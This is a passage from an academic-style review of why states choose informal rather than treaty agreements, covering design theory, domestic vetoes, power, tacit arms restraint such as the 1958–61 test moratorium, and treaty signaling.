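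Some states break a rule to cheat, hoping that their partners will keep complying, and may try to hide the breach. Others want to change the rule, so they break it openly and hope the rest will follow. Soft law makes both easier. Guzman and Meyer expect states to choose it when they are unsure that current rules will suit future conditions, when they doubt that they could renegotiate those rules, and when one state or a small group could lead the others to a new rule. But cooperation could collapse if several states announced competing changes.

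Their main example is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets nonbinding guidelines for nuclear exports and had 45 members when they wrote. The group formed in response to India's 1974 nuclear test. Its guidelines ruled out civilian nuclear trade with India, which had not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty or accepted the required safeguards. By 2005 the United States had come to see India as a stable democracy and a promising market, and thought leaving it outside the system was undermining efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. It negotiated a nuclear deal with India without first going to the group. Congress changed American law in December 2006, and the group accepted the trade on September 6, 2008.

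The episode shows that a powerful state can get soft rules changed without formal renegotiation, but it is much weaker evidence that the change benefited the group. Many members had criticized the American decision, and Guzman and Meyer themselves call the result a "fait accompli". They also accept that a leading state can push through a change that leaves others worse off if it can credibly threaten not to return to the old rules.

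### Binding but shallow, or nonbinding and deep

In practice, states negotiate an agreement's legal form and its terms together, rather than settling the terms first. Scholars call an agreement deep if it requires states to do much that they would not have done otherwise, and shallow if it mostly records what they were already doing. Raustiala treats legal form, depth and monitoring as linked choices. A government that is unsure whether it can comply will insist on weaker terms if the text will be binding. If its partners accept a nonbinding text, they can demand more from it in return. Guzman and Meyer share this view and conclude that soft law will often change conduct more than hard law would.

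Guzman had already worked through a similar trade-off, using an imagined agreement between the United States and India on telephone support jobs. The best terms would bring the two countries a joint gain of 100. But there is a 50 percent chance that American opposition to moving the jobs abroad would lead Washington to break the agreement, with a loss of reputation worth 30. The expected value is therefore 100 − 0.5 × 30 = 85. Weaker terms, perhaps without American money for training, would bring only 95 but cut the risk of a breach to 10 percent. Their expected value is 95 − 0.1 × 30 = 92, so the two countries choose them. Raustiala argues that they could also keep the ambitious terms and make the agreement nonbinding.

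This makes compliance rates a poor guide to which form works better. A treaty that requires nothing new can have perfect compliance and no effect. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, in another article that Simmons and Steinberg reprint, argue that compliance with treaties is often high for this reason. A nonbinding agreement could achieve more even if states only half keep it, although a government could also accept ambitious nonbinding terms because it does not intend to keep them.

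The 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change is a treaty that combines the two forms. Article 4 obliges each party to prepare a national climate target and submit a new one every five years, and Article 13 obliges parties to report on their progress. But each government chooses its own target and has no legal duty to achieve it. The committee that oversees compliance under Article 15 must be "non-adversarial and non-punitive". On the scale of Abbott and colleagues, obligation is high for procedure and low for results, and delegation is low throughout.

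The 1997 Kyoto Protocol set binding numerical targets, but only for industrialized countries. The United States never ratified it, and Canada, whose emissions were far above its limit, announced in 2011 that it was leaving. The Paris Agreement brought in nearly every country, including China and India, which had no targets under Kyoto. This is good evidence that states will accept a wider agreement when their targets do not bind them.

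It is less clear that governments will accept deeper commitments when their targets are nonbinding. A government that sets its own target can promise what it was already planning to do, and nobody can observe what target it would have accepted under a binding system. Nonbinding targets also did not keep the United States in the Paris Agreement. It left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026, even though it could have missed its target without breaking the treaty.

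### What would count against the design view

The design view would be hard to defend if states regularly chose treaties where they expected breaches that no treaty could prevent, or nonbinding texts where a treaty would have stopped cheating with few drawbacks. Nobody can observe these risks directly, so any test has to rely on cruder predictions. Guzman expects binding form, dispute settlement and monitoring to be more common in multilateral agreements than in bilateral ones, and more common where compliance is a low-stakes matter, tribunals are accurate and a breach is unlikely.

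The available evidence is mixed. Of 100 treaties Guzman surveyed, only 20 provided for dispute settlement, and 12 of those were bilateral investment treaties. This goes against the prediction about multilateral agreements, but it fits the underlying theory rather well, because violators of investment treaties pay money, so enforcement destroys less value.

Koremenos (2020), in *The Continent of International Law*, used a random sample of agreements from the UN's treaty series and found dispute settlement provisions in about half. The difference from Guzman's 20 percent may come from the samples or from what each study counted as dispute settlement. Fewer than a third of the environmental agreements had such provisions, compared with about twice that share of the human rights agreements. A plausible design explanation here too is that a government cannot usefully punish another for mistreating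 its citizens by mistreating its own citizens, so human rights agreements need some other form of enforcement. But the sample contains only agreements that states registered with the UN, so it reveals little about why they make nonbinding ones.

High-stakes agreements are a harder test because design theorists disagree about them. Abbott and Snidal expect hard law where cheating would be especially costly, while Guzman expects states to avoid strong commitments where the stakes are high. The US–Soviet arms treaties were binding and precise, as Abbott and Snidal would expect, but had no tribunal, as Guzman would expect. Design theory can accommodate either choice, so it does not explain much about nuclear arms agreements.

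Shaffer and Pollack raise a different objection, that states often disagree about who should benefit. Where powerful states want the same thing, soft law can make a later treaty easier to reach or fill in the details of an existing one. Where they disagree, each promotes whichever rules favor it, and may use a new nonbinding text to undermine an existing treaty. Shaffer and Pollack's main example is the dispute between the United States and the European Union over genetically modified food. When nonbinding standards can affect a binding trade dispute, governments fight over them as they would over a treaty, and soft law loses much of its flexibility.

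Disagreements over form pose a similar problem for the design view. When Bush wanted a nonbinding arms agreement with Russia and Putin insisted on a treaty, the form they settled on may still have had the greatest joint value, but it could equally have depended on which leader cared more or bargained better. The design view works best if the side that gives way on form can get something in return, and governments do not always have something suitable to trade.

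States may not choose as carefully as the design view assumes. Climate Home News' *Why legal form matters at international climate negotiations* describes research by the legal scholar Jean Galbraith on optional treaty commitments. Galbraith advises negotiators who want a robust treaty to let states opt out of a commitment rather than ask them to opt in, because biases affect how states respond to the way the choice is presented. A government that weighed only costs and benefits should usually make the same choice either way.

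Guzman's theory also affects how to interpret existing agreements. In 1998 the International Labour Organization adopted a declaration on basic rights at work, with some monitoring but no sanctions. Some people argued that countries should be able to enforce these rights through trade sanctions because nothing else would work. Guzman argues instead that if governments left enforcement out, the presumption should be that they thought its benefits too small to justify the losses a breach would cause. He also sees no evidence that they would have accepted the same rights with sanctions attached.

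That presumption is sound only if governments leave provisions out for the reason Guzman gives. Koremenos notes that a provision may instead be unnecessary for the problem, or another feature may serve the same purpose. For example, very precise wording can remove the need for a tribunal to interpret it. States may also deliberately leave out a provision that would have been useful. The text of the agreement will look the same in each case.

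## The domestic politics and power view: informality avoids vetoes

On the domestic politics view, governments often choose informal agreements because formal ones would let someone at home block them. At a House hearing in 2015, Secretary of State John Kerry said the Obama administration had not made its nuclear deal with Iran a treaty because "you can't pass a treaty anymore". He had spent years trying to get treaties through the Senate, and his answer was about that difficulty rather than the deal's subject or the risk of a breach. A related view holds that strong states like informality because it leaves them freer to use their strength. If either view is right, an agreement may be informal because that suited the officials who negotiated it or the stronger state, rather than because it was best for the parties jointly.

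### What each form requires at home

An American president can choose among several forms of agreement:

| Form | Approval needed | Permitted subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two thirds of the senators present | Very wide |
| Executive agreement backed by Congress | An act of Congress, before or after the negotiations | Whatever the act covers |
| Executive agreement on the president's own authority | None | Narrow, such as recognizing governments and settling claims |
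| Nonbinding agreement | None | Practically anything |

If all 100 senators vote, 34 of them can defeat a treaty. Bradley and colleagues find it unsurprising that presidents facing a gridlocked Congress turned to informal agreements, which need no vote and can cover almost any subject. The reasoning dates back to at least 1919, when Secretary of State Robert Lansing told senators that a 1917 agreement with Japan about China had no binding force and only declared American policy for as long as the president and the State Department wanted to continue it.

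However, much of the appeal of informal agreements is that they require less bureaucratic approval. An agency that wants a binding agreement needs the State Department's permission to start negotiating and again to conclude the deal. An official at the Federal Trade Commission said that a nonbinding one involves a quick exchange of emails, in which the State Department might suggest changing "shall" to "intend to". Foreign agencies face similar rules. An official at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission said that its counterparts in Canada, Australia and India can sign only nonbinding arrangements on their own authority. Congress rarely objects to the executive agreements it receives, so fear of a veto cannot explain most of the thousands of nonbinding agreements that agencies make, though it better explains the few that divide the country.

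China's constitution gives the power to ratify treaties and important agreements to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which acts for the legislature between its annual sessions. A 1990 law on treaty procedure required the committee's approval for treaties on peace, borders or extradition and for any agreement that conflicted with existing Chinese law. It left many other agreements to the State Council, China's cabinet. The committee decides by majority vote. Because the Communist Party controls it, China's leaders have little reason to fear losing the vote, although they still have to go through the procedure.

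### The Iran deal

In the 2015 deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program in return for relief from sanctions. Majorities in both houses of Congress opposed the deal but could not block it under a law passed that year to let Congress review it. If the deal had been a treaty, it would have needed the support of two thirds of the Senate.

The administration avoided that vote by keeping the deal nonbinding and then lifting American sanctions under a power Congress had already given the president to waive them in the national interest. It handled the Paris Agreement's nonbinding emissions targets in much the same way, issuing the necessary regulations under existing statutes.

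A nonbinding agreement avoids Congress only if the president already has the legal power to carry it out. If the Iran nuclear deal had required new spending or a new statute, the administration would have needed Congress whether or not the deal was binding. Presidents can also abandon such an agreement without Congress, as Donald Trump did with the Iran deal in May 2018.

Bradley and colleagues think the United States probably could not have joined either agreement if the contested parts had been binding. The realistic alternative to a weak deal with Iran was therefore no deal. Design theorists could reply that they already count the difficulty of ratification as an obstacle to making an agreement. But most members of Congress opposed the deal itself, and treating their opposition as just an obstacle assumes that the deal was good for the United States, which was the point in dispute.

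### What Congress now learns

The reporting law that took effect in September 2023 requires the executive branch to report some nonbinding agreements to Congress each month, state the legal authority for each, and publish most of them. The law covers an agreement if it could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact on American foreign policy, or if the chair or senior opposition member of either chamber's foreign affairs committee asks for it in writing.

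The executive branch decides which agreements are significant, and it may define the term narrowly. For 1989 to 2019, Bradley and colleagues found 112 formal nonbinding agreements in the State Department's annual digest of significant developments in international law, compared with more than 2,300 in their own database. Lawmakers can ask for other agreements, but only if they know the agreements exist.

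The Defense Department's exemption covers the armed forces and the intelligence agencies, and applies even to important, unclassified agreements. A committee chair's request does not appear to override it. The law does not define "non-binding instrument", but Bradley and colleagues think it probably means formal nonbinding agreements. If so, the law would not cover an oral promise between leaders. Even where the law applies, it informs Congress without giving it a vote, so a president can still use a nonbinding agreement to avoid a veto.

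### Who sets up informal organizations

States also create organizations without a treaty. The Group of Twenty (G20) holds regular summits for leaders of major economies but has no founding treaty or permanent staff. Roger (2016), in *Preferences, Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations*, counted 31 such bodies in 1975 and 179 in 2005, when they made up about a third of all intergovernmental organizations.

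Vabulas and Snidal (2011), in *Informal Intergovernmental Organizations (IIGOs)*, argue that states use an informal organization instead of a formal one when they want speed, flexibility, ambiguity or weaker enforcement. States use both together when they are unsure what other states want or what will happen in the future, because they can use the informal organization to look for a solution at little risk and the formal one to carry it out. Vabulas and Snidal accept that informal organizations may struggle with complex problems that need a bureaucracy.

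The Basel Committee, where central banks and regulators agree on standards for supervising banks, fits this account. Its standards are not legally binding, and each country applies them to suit its own system. But Roger offers another explanation, that the central bankers and regulators who dominated international banking policy wanted to keep control of it. We cannot tell from one committee's history which motive mattered more.

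In Roger's theory, elected politicians and the departments they run tend to prefer treaties, which look impressive at home and are harder for their successors to undo. They settle for informal agreements when too many people could block a treaty. Independent regulators prefer informal agreements from the start, because a treaty would give legislators and diplomats a say in their work.

To test this, Roger took 90 organizations that 25 mostly rich democracies had created between 1950 and 2005, and identified who had negotiated each one. A delegate from an independent agency scored +1 and any other delegate −1. Roger averaged the scores within each country's delegation and gave larger economies more weight, as a rough measure of bargaining power. An existing index of how many political actors could block a policy change, weighted in the same way, measured domestic constraints. Seven other variables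 represented the functional explanations. Four of the nine variables had a statistically significant effect in the main analysis:

| Increase of one standard deviation in | Change in the probability that the organization is informal |
|---|---|
| Independence of the negotiators | +20 percentage points |
| Domestic constraints | +13 points |
| Scope for cheating | −15 points |
| Need for confidentiality | −9 points |

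The functional account is right that states prefer formal organizations where members would be tempted to cheat. But uncertainty about the future and the need to act quickly, two of its main explanations for informality, had no significant effect in Roger's analysis. The need for confidentiality had the opposite effect from the one functional theorists expected, though this may be because Roger measured it crudely, by assuming that any organization dealing with security or monetary policy needed secrecy.

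Roger found that, among organizations with similar constraints, opportunities to cheat and need for confidentiality, those with more independent negotiators were 27 to 35 percentage points more likely to be informal. Roger compared similar organizations because independent regulators may take the lead on problems that suit informality anyway.

The evidence about vetoes is weaker. Domestic constraints had an effect that was significant at the 5 percent level in the main analysis, but only at the 10 percent level in six of Roger's seven alternative versions. Roger suggests that legislative gridlock and the spread of independent agencies caused the rise in informal organizations since the 1970s. That is plausible, but the study tested which organizations were informal, not why their number grew.

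### What strong states gain

Domestic politics in one powerful country can determine the form of an agreement for all parties. In the 1940s, governments negotiated a charter for an International Trade Organization. Domestic opposition in the United States led American officials to build up the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a provisional arrangement with no organization, instead. Roger notes that European governments may have preferred something more formal, but they needed the American market and had to accept the arrangement.

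In *Informal governance in international organizations*, Stone (2013) argues that strong states benefit from informality more generally. Stone writes about unwritten practices inside organizations, most of which have treaties, but the reasoning also applies to agreements. A powerful state has good alternatives to cooperation, so it cannot credibly promise to follow rules that would badly hurt it. Weaker members want it to stay, so they let it take control when its vital interests are at stake. In return, they get more votes and formal rights in ordinary times than their strength would justify.

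Stone's main example is the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble. The United States can influence the IMF's decisions more easily because outsiders find them hard to follow and the executive board is weak. One of the studies Stone introduces found that countries with close political ties to Washington received larger loans. Other members would find it hard to defend a written rule granting this favor. The unwritten practice lasts as long as the United States does not use it too often, because members will leave if the drawbacks of belonging outweigh the benefits.

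Stone expects more informality where power is more unequal and where the leading state's interests are more volatile. But another study in the same collection, on lawmaking in the European Union, found that governments informally deferred to whichever of them faced serious trouble at home, regardless of its material power.

Strong states can also use soft law to counter hard law. When the European Union faced possible WTO cases over measures to protect its culture, it and its allies promoted nonbinding declarations on cultural diversity, first in the Council of Europe and then, in 2001, in UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency. According to Shaffer and Pollack, they wanted to soften the trade rules. A convention followed in 2005, but it provided only for voluntary conciliation of disputes.

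Yet Shaffer and Pollack expect weaker states to depend on this tactic more than strong ones, since strong states can often get a new treaty. In the 1970s developing countries used soft law, passing UN resolutions that asserted their right to decide how much compensation to pay for foreign property they nationalized. The United States used hard law in the same dispute, signing more than forty bilateral investment treaties from the early 1980s. It is more accurate to say that strong states prefer informality when a rule would restrain them and treaties when it would restrain others.

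### A government with no veto to fear

The three explanations make different predictions about a government that could ratify any treaty it liked. On the design view, it would still choose informality whenever sanctions for a breach would destroy more value than they protected. If governments choose informality mainly to avoid vetoes, this one would usually choose treaties, since it could gain their prestige and permanence without having to overcome domestic opposition. On the power view, its choice would depend on whether it was the stronger party.

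Roger's data cannot distinguish between them, because the sample leaves out autocracies. Roger doubts that the theory would work the same way where rulers face few domestic constraints and regulators have little real independence.

Stone describes research by Anastassia Obydenkova and Alexander Libman on the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, including Russia, with mostly undemocratic governments. The group has produced a great many treaties, as the veto explanation would predict. But cooperation is shallow outside Russia, Belarus and Kazakhstan, and Obydenkova and Libman consider most of the treaties symbolic. When a government can ratify a treaty easily, its partners learn less from the treaty about how much support the promise has.

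Agreements between a democracy and an autocracy are poor evidence of what the autocracy wants, because a veto in either country is enough to rule out a treaty. An agreement between the United States and China might be informal only because a treaty would need the Senate's consent. China's agreements with other governments that have little to fear from their legislatures would be better evidence of its own preferences.

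## The tacit restraint view: rivals can hold back without any agreed text

Two rivals can sometimes avoid choosing between a formal and an informal agreement, because neither needs the other's promise. Each holds back only as long as the other does. The economist Thomas Schelling made this argument in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (1960, reprinted 2005). When the essay appeared, the United States and the Soviet Union had apparently gone almost two years without a nuclear test, although they had signed nothing and could not inspect each other's territory. Each was giving up improvements to its weapons, and each would probably have resumed testing if the other had. Schelling pointed out that states also keep signed arms treaties mainly because they expect the other side to respond in kind if they break them. The same threat sustains cooperation in the repeated game described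 earlier.

Such restraint does not require trust. Ancient despots who hated each other exchanged hostages and drank wine from the same glass. Schelling thought rivals might see their common interest more clearly if they stopped pretending to trust each other.

Schelling gave several other examples of tacit restraint. American bombers on patrol stayed behind certain lines that the Soviets could presumably recognize. Neither side jammed the other's military communications. Both governments often seemed to deny that anyone could fight a serious limited war without nuclear weapons, yet Schelling thought both might abstain from using them in one. He doubted that a written document would strengthen this restraint much, because a rival's self-interest is more convincing than a claim of good faith. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, although fear of retaliation could explain much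 of that without a shared understanding about limits.

Most of these understandings concerned how the two sides used their weapons, not how many they owned. One plausible reason is that a rival can follow a bomber's route more easily than it can count a stockpile.

### Why all-or-nothing limits are easier to keep

Negotiators can write down a complicated limit, but states that rely on tacit restraint must each infer the same limit from the other's conduct. Schelling therefore concluded that tacit limits have to be simple and obvious. They should rest on differences of kind, such as those between land and water, between the two sides of a border, or between sending an ally supplies and sending it troops. Even a parallel of latitude can work, because both sides can find it on a map.

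Two states at war could more easily keep to a tacit limit of no nuclear weapons than to one that allowed small ones. If the limit is zero, the first explosion shows that someone has crossed it. With a limit on size, the states would have to settle on the same maximum without discussing it, measure each explosion, and decide whether a slight excess was a breach or a mistake. It would also be hard to say why a state that had gone from 10 kilotons (the explosive force of 10,000 tons of TNT) to 12 should stop there. Schelling applied the same reasoning to nuclear tests, and expected a complete halt to last longer than a selective one in which each side chose its own permitted sizes, altitudes and locations.

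A simple limit may suit one side better than the other. Schelling thought this could even help, because circumstances set the limit and neither rival had to accept the other's terms. But states do reject limits that are too lopsided. According to Bunn and Holloway's *Arms Control without Treaties?* (1998), the Carter administration wanted to cancel the neutron bomb and asked Moscow for restraint in some other area, because the Soviets had no neutron bomb to give up. Moscow instead proposed that both sides renounce neutron bombs, which Washington rejected as inadequate.

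A state also has to show its rival, through its conduct, what it expects in return. A clear treaty can work even if the parties misunderstand each other's motives, but without a text the rival has to infer the purpose of the state's actions. Schelling imagined the United States putting more of its missiles on submarines, which can survive a surprise attack and so need not fire in haste. The United States might be willing to continue only if the Soviet Union also chose weapons of this kind, but Soviet officials might not realize that it was proposing anything.

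### When each side misreads the other

George Downs and David Rocke examined how such misunderstandings affect arms races. In *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control* (1987), they distinguish tacit bargaining, which means influencing a rival through conduct, from coercion because the outcome requires some voluntary cooperation from both sides. For example, a state at war might refrain from using chemical weapons in the hope that its enemy will do the same.

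*Why are some international agreements informal?* credits Downs and Rocke with showing that imperfect information can produce inadvertent arms races. In *Arms Races and Cooperation*, Downs, Rocke and Siverson list deliberate misrepresentation, poor intelligence, mistakes of interpretation and problems of control as sources of error. A government may therefore misjudge its rival even with good photographs of the rival's missiles.

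An example with invented numbers shows how this can start an arms race that neither state wants. Two states want to stop adding missiles, but each overestimates the other's additions by 10 a year. In the first year neither adds any, but each thinks the other has added 10. If both follow strict reciprocity and match what they think the other added, both add 10 in the second year. Each then thinks the other added 20, so both add 20 in the third year, 30 in the fourth, and so on without limit.

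If each state adds only half of what it thinks the other added, the additions are 5 missiles in the second year, 7.5 in the third and 8.75 in the fourth, and they never exceed 10. In general, if each state adds a fraction k of what it thinks the other added, and overestimates that number by e, the yearly additions level off at ke/(1 − k). With e = 10, they level off at 10 missiles a year when k = 0.5 and at 40 when k = 0.8, but they never level off when k = 1.

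States that often misread each other should therefore retaliate somewhat less than the apparent provocation would warrant. The harshest retaliation was the best deterrent in the earlier game only because neither side ever made a mistake. If states can misread each other, the same policy would let a single false alarm end restraint for good. Retaliating too weakly is also dangerous, because a rival that really adds 100 missiles and faces only about 50 in return may decide that cheating is worthwhile. The right strength depends on how large the errors are and how tempting it is to cheat.

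Downs and Rocke explored these problems by simulating an arms race in which a state tries seven strategies against three kinds of rival. The first keeps arming whatever happens, the second reciprocates fully, and the third answers a cooperative gesture with a smaller one, which they call cautious reciprocity. A state facing the third kind could easily mistake caution for rejection and give up too soon. The simulation also assumed a certain level of bias in how states see each other. Downs and Rocke considered any smaller bias "historically naive", but found that a larger one made tacit bargaining almost impossible.

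Washington may have misread Soviet restraint in this way during the Cold War. Between 1953 and 1961 Nikita Khrushchev cut the Soviet armed forces by more than two million men, expecting some response from NATO. The Eisenhower administration dismissed the cuts as propaganda that economic conditions had forced on Moscow. In 1961, after Khrushchev put pressure on West Berlin, John F. Kennedy called up reserves and sought more money for missiles, and Khrushchev publicly abandoned the latest cuts. Washington's interpretation had some basis, since economic needs probably did play a major part in the cuts and Khrushchev was threatening the West while he made them.

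One gesture is rarely enough to correct a hostile image. Bunn and Holloway cite quantitative studies comparing two ways to begin mutual restraint. In one, a state takes a single conciliatory step and waits for a response. In the other, it announces a series of steps, invites the rival to reciprocate, and continues for a while even if the rival does not. In these studies, the second approach was much more effective because a single step seldom overcame the rival government's inertia.

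### The nuclear test moratorium, 1958–1961

On March 31, 1958, just after finishing an intense series of nuclear tests, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing, but might resume if the United States and Britain did not stop too. The United States was about to begin its own series, and the timing angered Eisenhower, though the idea interested him. He went ahead with the series and ordered extra tests in case a pause followed. On August 22 he announced that the United States would suspend testing from October 31.

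Both sides then hurried to test while they still could. The Soviets carried out 17 tests in September and October and two more, on November 1 and 3, after the American suspension had begun. McDonnell (2023), in *Working with the Adversary*, explains that Eisenhower disregarded these late tests partly because he hoped the Soviets would stop. A government that insisted on strict reciprocity might have ended the moratorium in its first week.

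The pause was supposed to allow time to negotiate a permanent ban in Geneva, but the talks got stuck on verification. American scientists had believed that instruments could detect underground explosions down to about 5 kilotons. By January 1959, data from the latest American tests had raised that figure to about 20 kilotons, more than the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Washington therefore wanted more monitoring stations and inspections on Soviet territory than Moscow would accept.

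The agreed moratorium on nuclear testing expired at the end of 1959. Eisenhower declared that the United States was free to test but would continue to abstain, and Moscow had already promised not to test unless the West did. From then on, the halt depended on each side's conduct and loose public statements.

Even this clear limit was ambiguous for very small experiments. In October 1959 Eisenhower approved experiments for January 1960 with a nuclear yield of less than one pound of TNT. They were far too small to detect from abroad, and it is unclear whether they were meant to make weapons safer or to study how a cheating state might hide a test. McDonnell thinks such experiments violated at least the spirit of the moratorium.

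Suspicion of cheating did more damage than any known cheating. In April 1961 American intelligence agencies concluded that the Soviets had probably not tested, because exposure would have done them too much political harm. In May Robert Komer, a White House aide, wrote that the military case for testing rested less on what the United States would gain than on the growing risk of secret Soviet tests. Without inspections, American officials could not rule out such tests, and each month of restraint made some of them more nervous.

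The testing halt ended quickly. At a summit in Vienna in early June, Khrushchev insisted on no more than three inspections a year and renewed his threats over West Berlin. Kennedy began looking for a way to leave the talks that would put the blame on Moscow. In July Defense Secretary Robert McNamara recommended preparing to test. On August 30 the Soviets announced that they would resume testing, citing the tests France had begun in 1960, and they did so on September 1. The United States followed with an underground test on September 15. On October 30 the Soviets set off the largest bomb ever tested, at about 50 megatons, a sign that they had been preparing while the halt was still in force.

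The moratorium had lasted two years and ten months. A treaty with inspections might have calmed American fears, but Moscow had refused the inspections Washington wanted, so without the moratorium testing would probably have continued. Tacit restraint slowed the arms race during that time, but it did not settle the dispute over inspections that had prevented a treaty.

In June 1963 Kennedy tried again with a limit that was easier to monitor. He announced that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. A pause in Soviet testing followed, and within two months the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty that banned all but underground tests.

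### The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991–1992

In August 1991 a failed coup in Moscow hastened the breakup of the Soviet Union. Thousands of its smaller nuclear weapons, such as artillery shells and land mines, were in places that the central government might soon lose. These nonstrategic weapons were more widely dispersed than long-range missiles and less tightly controlled. George H. W. Bush responded with a set of unilateral measures and challenged Mikhail Gorbachev to take similar steps. Over the next four months the two sides made these main pledges:

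| Date | Leader | Main pledges |
|---|---|---|
| September 27, 1991 | Bush | Bring home all nuclear artillery shells and short-range missile warheads; remove nonstrategic nuclear weapons from surface ships; dismantle more than 3,000 weapons and store more than 1,000; take long-range bombers off alert |
| October 5, 1991 | Gorbachev | Withdraw nonstrategic weapons, expected to number more than 10,000, from ships and regional outposts; take bombers and about 500 long-range missiles off alert |
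| January 28, 1992 | Bush | Stop building B-2 bombers after the twentieth; cancel a small long-range missile |
| January 29, 1992 | Boris Yeltsin, for Russia | Destroy a third of sea-based nonstrategic weapons, half of the warheads for air defense missiles and half of the nonstrategic weapons for aircraft |

Bush did not make the withdrawals depend on a Soviet response. *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (Koch, 2018) reports that only his proposals for talks and for a formal agreement, which became the START II treaty, required reciprocity. Moscow and America's close allies learned of the initiative only hours before the announcement. Bush could order the withdrawals as commander in chief, without the Senate's consent. He also took little risk at first, because he could have sent the weapons back if Gorbachev had done nothing.

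The changes were very fast for arms control. Gorbachev replied in eight days. By May 1992 Russia had brought home the nonstrategic weapons from the other former Soviet republics, and in July Bush announced that the worldwide American withdrawal was complete. The US nuclear stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994. Koch finds no other period when it fell so far so quickly, although the initiatives were not the only cause.

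The pledges did not provide for inspections. A satellite can photograph a missile leaving its base but cannot show whether workers in a closed building have dismantled a warhead. In early 1998 Bunn and Holloway cited reports that the United States and Russia were dismantling 1,500 to 2,000 warheads a year. The two governments still had no comprehensive agreement on how to count dismantled weapons or the nuclear material from them.

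Yeltsin's pledges were particularly hard to check because they called for partial cuts. Russia did not publish the size of the stockpiles it had promised to cut by a third or a half, so outsiders could not tell when it had cut enough. Gorbachev's promise to remove nonstrategic nuclear weapons from ships was easier to check, since finding a single one aboard would have shown a breach.

The dispute that followed was therefore impossible to settle. In 2004 Stephen Rademaker, a US assistant secretary of state, expressed concern that Russia had not entirely fulfilled its commitments. The Russian foreign ministry answered that the measures were goodwill gestures, not obligations. A treaty would have removed that defense, though it would not have guaranteed compliance. Sokov and Potter (2018), in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992*, warned that mutual accusations of noncompliance could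 destroy the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The United States left that treaty in 2019.

The initiatives may also owe less to reciprocity than their timing suggests. The Soviets had begun to withdraw weapons from the outlying republics before Bush spoke, and both governments feared that Moscow would lose control of them. The weapons were losing their military purpose as the Cold War ended. The episode is good evidence that rivals can coordinate quickly without a treaty when each wants to do much the same thing anyway, but weaker evidence that they will hold back when cheating is tempting.

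### What makes tacit restraint hold

These cases suggest that tacit restraint is most likely to last when each side can see what the other is doing and recognize a breach at once. Fallout made atmospheric tests hard to hide, and both countries stopped them by treaty soon after Kennedy's offer. Small underground tests were easier to conceal, and American fear of secret tests helped undermine the earlier moratorium. Slow detection makes the problem worse because the cheat can build up a lead before being caught.

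A clear limit helps only if new technology does not blur it. In 1983 the Soviet Union promised not to be the first to put anti-satellite weapons into space, and in 1985 Gorbachev announced that its moratorium on testing them would continue. The Reagan administration tested an anti-satellite weapon anyway that year, but in 1986 Congress cut off money for tests against objects in space as long as the Soviets also held back. Congress kept restricting tests in various forms until 1995. In 1997 the Clinton administration approved firing a laser at an American satellite and argued that this was a defensive experiment to learn how vulnerable the satellite was, though another government could reasonably have called it a weapons test.

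How much a state can gain by cheating first also matters. Bush could bring home artillery shells without worrying much that Moscow would keep a few, because extra shells would not have given the Soviets a decisive advantage. A secret series of nuclear tests was more worrying because it might have produced a better weapon. McDonnell finds that nuclear cooperation between great powers is more likely to last when neither expects the other to gain an advantage from it, and when leaders care more about the long term than about immediate gains.

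A state that can respond quickly can take more risk. The United States needed only two weeks to resume underground testing in 1961, which limited what the Soviets could gain by going first. But preparations to respond can look like preparations to cheat. When McNamara recommended in July 1961 that the United States get ready to test, a Soviet observer who knew of it could have taken it as a sign that Washington was about to break the moratorium. Storing weapons rather than destroying them also makes it easier to respond, but the stored weapons continue to worry the rival.

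States that hold back without a written agreement usually still talk to each other. Bunn and Holloway studied nine American and Soviet attempts at reciprocal restraint between 1953 and 1992. In all but one of the successful cases from 1957 to 1972, the state that moved first made its restraint conditional on an equivalent response, which involved some bargaining. Bunn and Holloway believe that secret talks preceded every successful case of this kind in the years after the Cuban missile crisis. Private talks let a leader find out what the rival would do before taking a risk that domestic opponents might criticize.

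The exception was that the United States and the Soviet Union held back from attacking each other's reconnaissance satellites. American officials told Congress and the press that they had no intention of destroying Soviet satellites. The circumstances were unusually favorable, since both countries wanted to keep their own satellites, the limit ruled out every attack, and either could retaliate if attacked. Even so, the two countries later protected the satellites in a binding agreement, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972.

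## The case for treaties, and whether binding form changes conduct

American and Soviet restraint toward each other's satellites was already working when the two governments wrote it into a treaty. Making a treaty takes effort, not least because legislators may want something in return for their votes. Defenders of formal agreements argue that the effort is worthwhile partly because it gives a partner information that talk cannot.

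### What the cost of a treaty reveals

A government that plans to cheat will make the same promises as one that plans to comply, since promising is easy for both. Ratifying a treaty is harder. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, point out that a government usually needs broader support to ratify a treaty than to announce a policy, because its supporters must accept limits on its future choices as well as the policy itself. A government that expects to break the treaty has less reason to seek that support.

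Suppose, as an illustration, that a sincere state expects to gain 50 over an agreement's lifetime, while an exploiter expects to gain only 15 by cheating until its partner finds out and ends the deal. If ratification imposes a burden of 20 on either government, in favors and delay, the sincere state still gains 30, but the exploiter would lose 5 and so refuses to sign. Any burden between 15 and 50 separates the two. An informal agreement imposes no such burden, so both accept it and the partner learns nothing about either.

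The signal fails if cheating is valuable enough, because an exploiter that expects to gain 60 would accept any burden that a sincere state would accept. It also fails if the exploiter can ratify easily, as can governments with compliant legislatures, such as China's.

### Verdier's dilemma

In *The dilemma of informal governance with outside option as solution*, Verdier (2015) argues that states choose informal agreements to avoid the burdens of a treaty, but that those burdens also deter cheating. If they do, it is puzzling that informal agreements survive.

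In Verdier's model, two countries deal with each other repeatedly, and circumstances decide which of them should give way each time. "Harmony types" are countries that benefit even when they give way, so they cooperate whatever the other does. "PD types", named after the prisoner's dilemma, do better in any single round by refusing. The argument then has four steps:

1. An informal agreement, as Verdier defines it, carries no punishment for refusing to give way. PD types therefore cheat, and only harmony types keep the agreement.
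2. Informality is thus safe only between states whose interests already align. But a state cannot see its partner's type. Washington, for example, cannot be certain that Moscow would rather Iran had no nuclear weapons.
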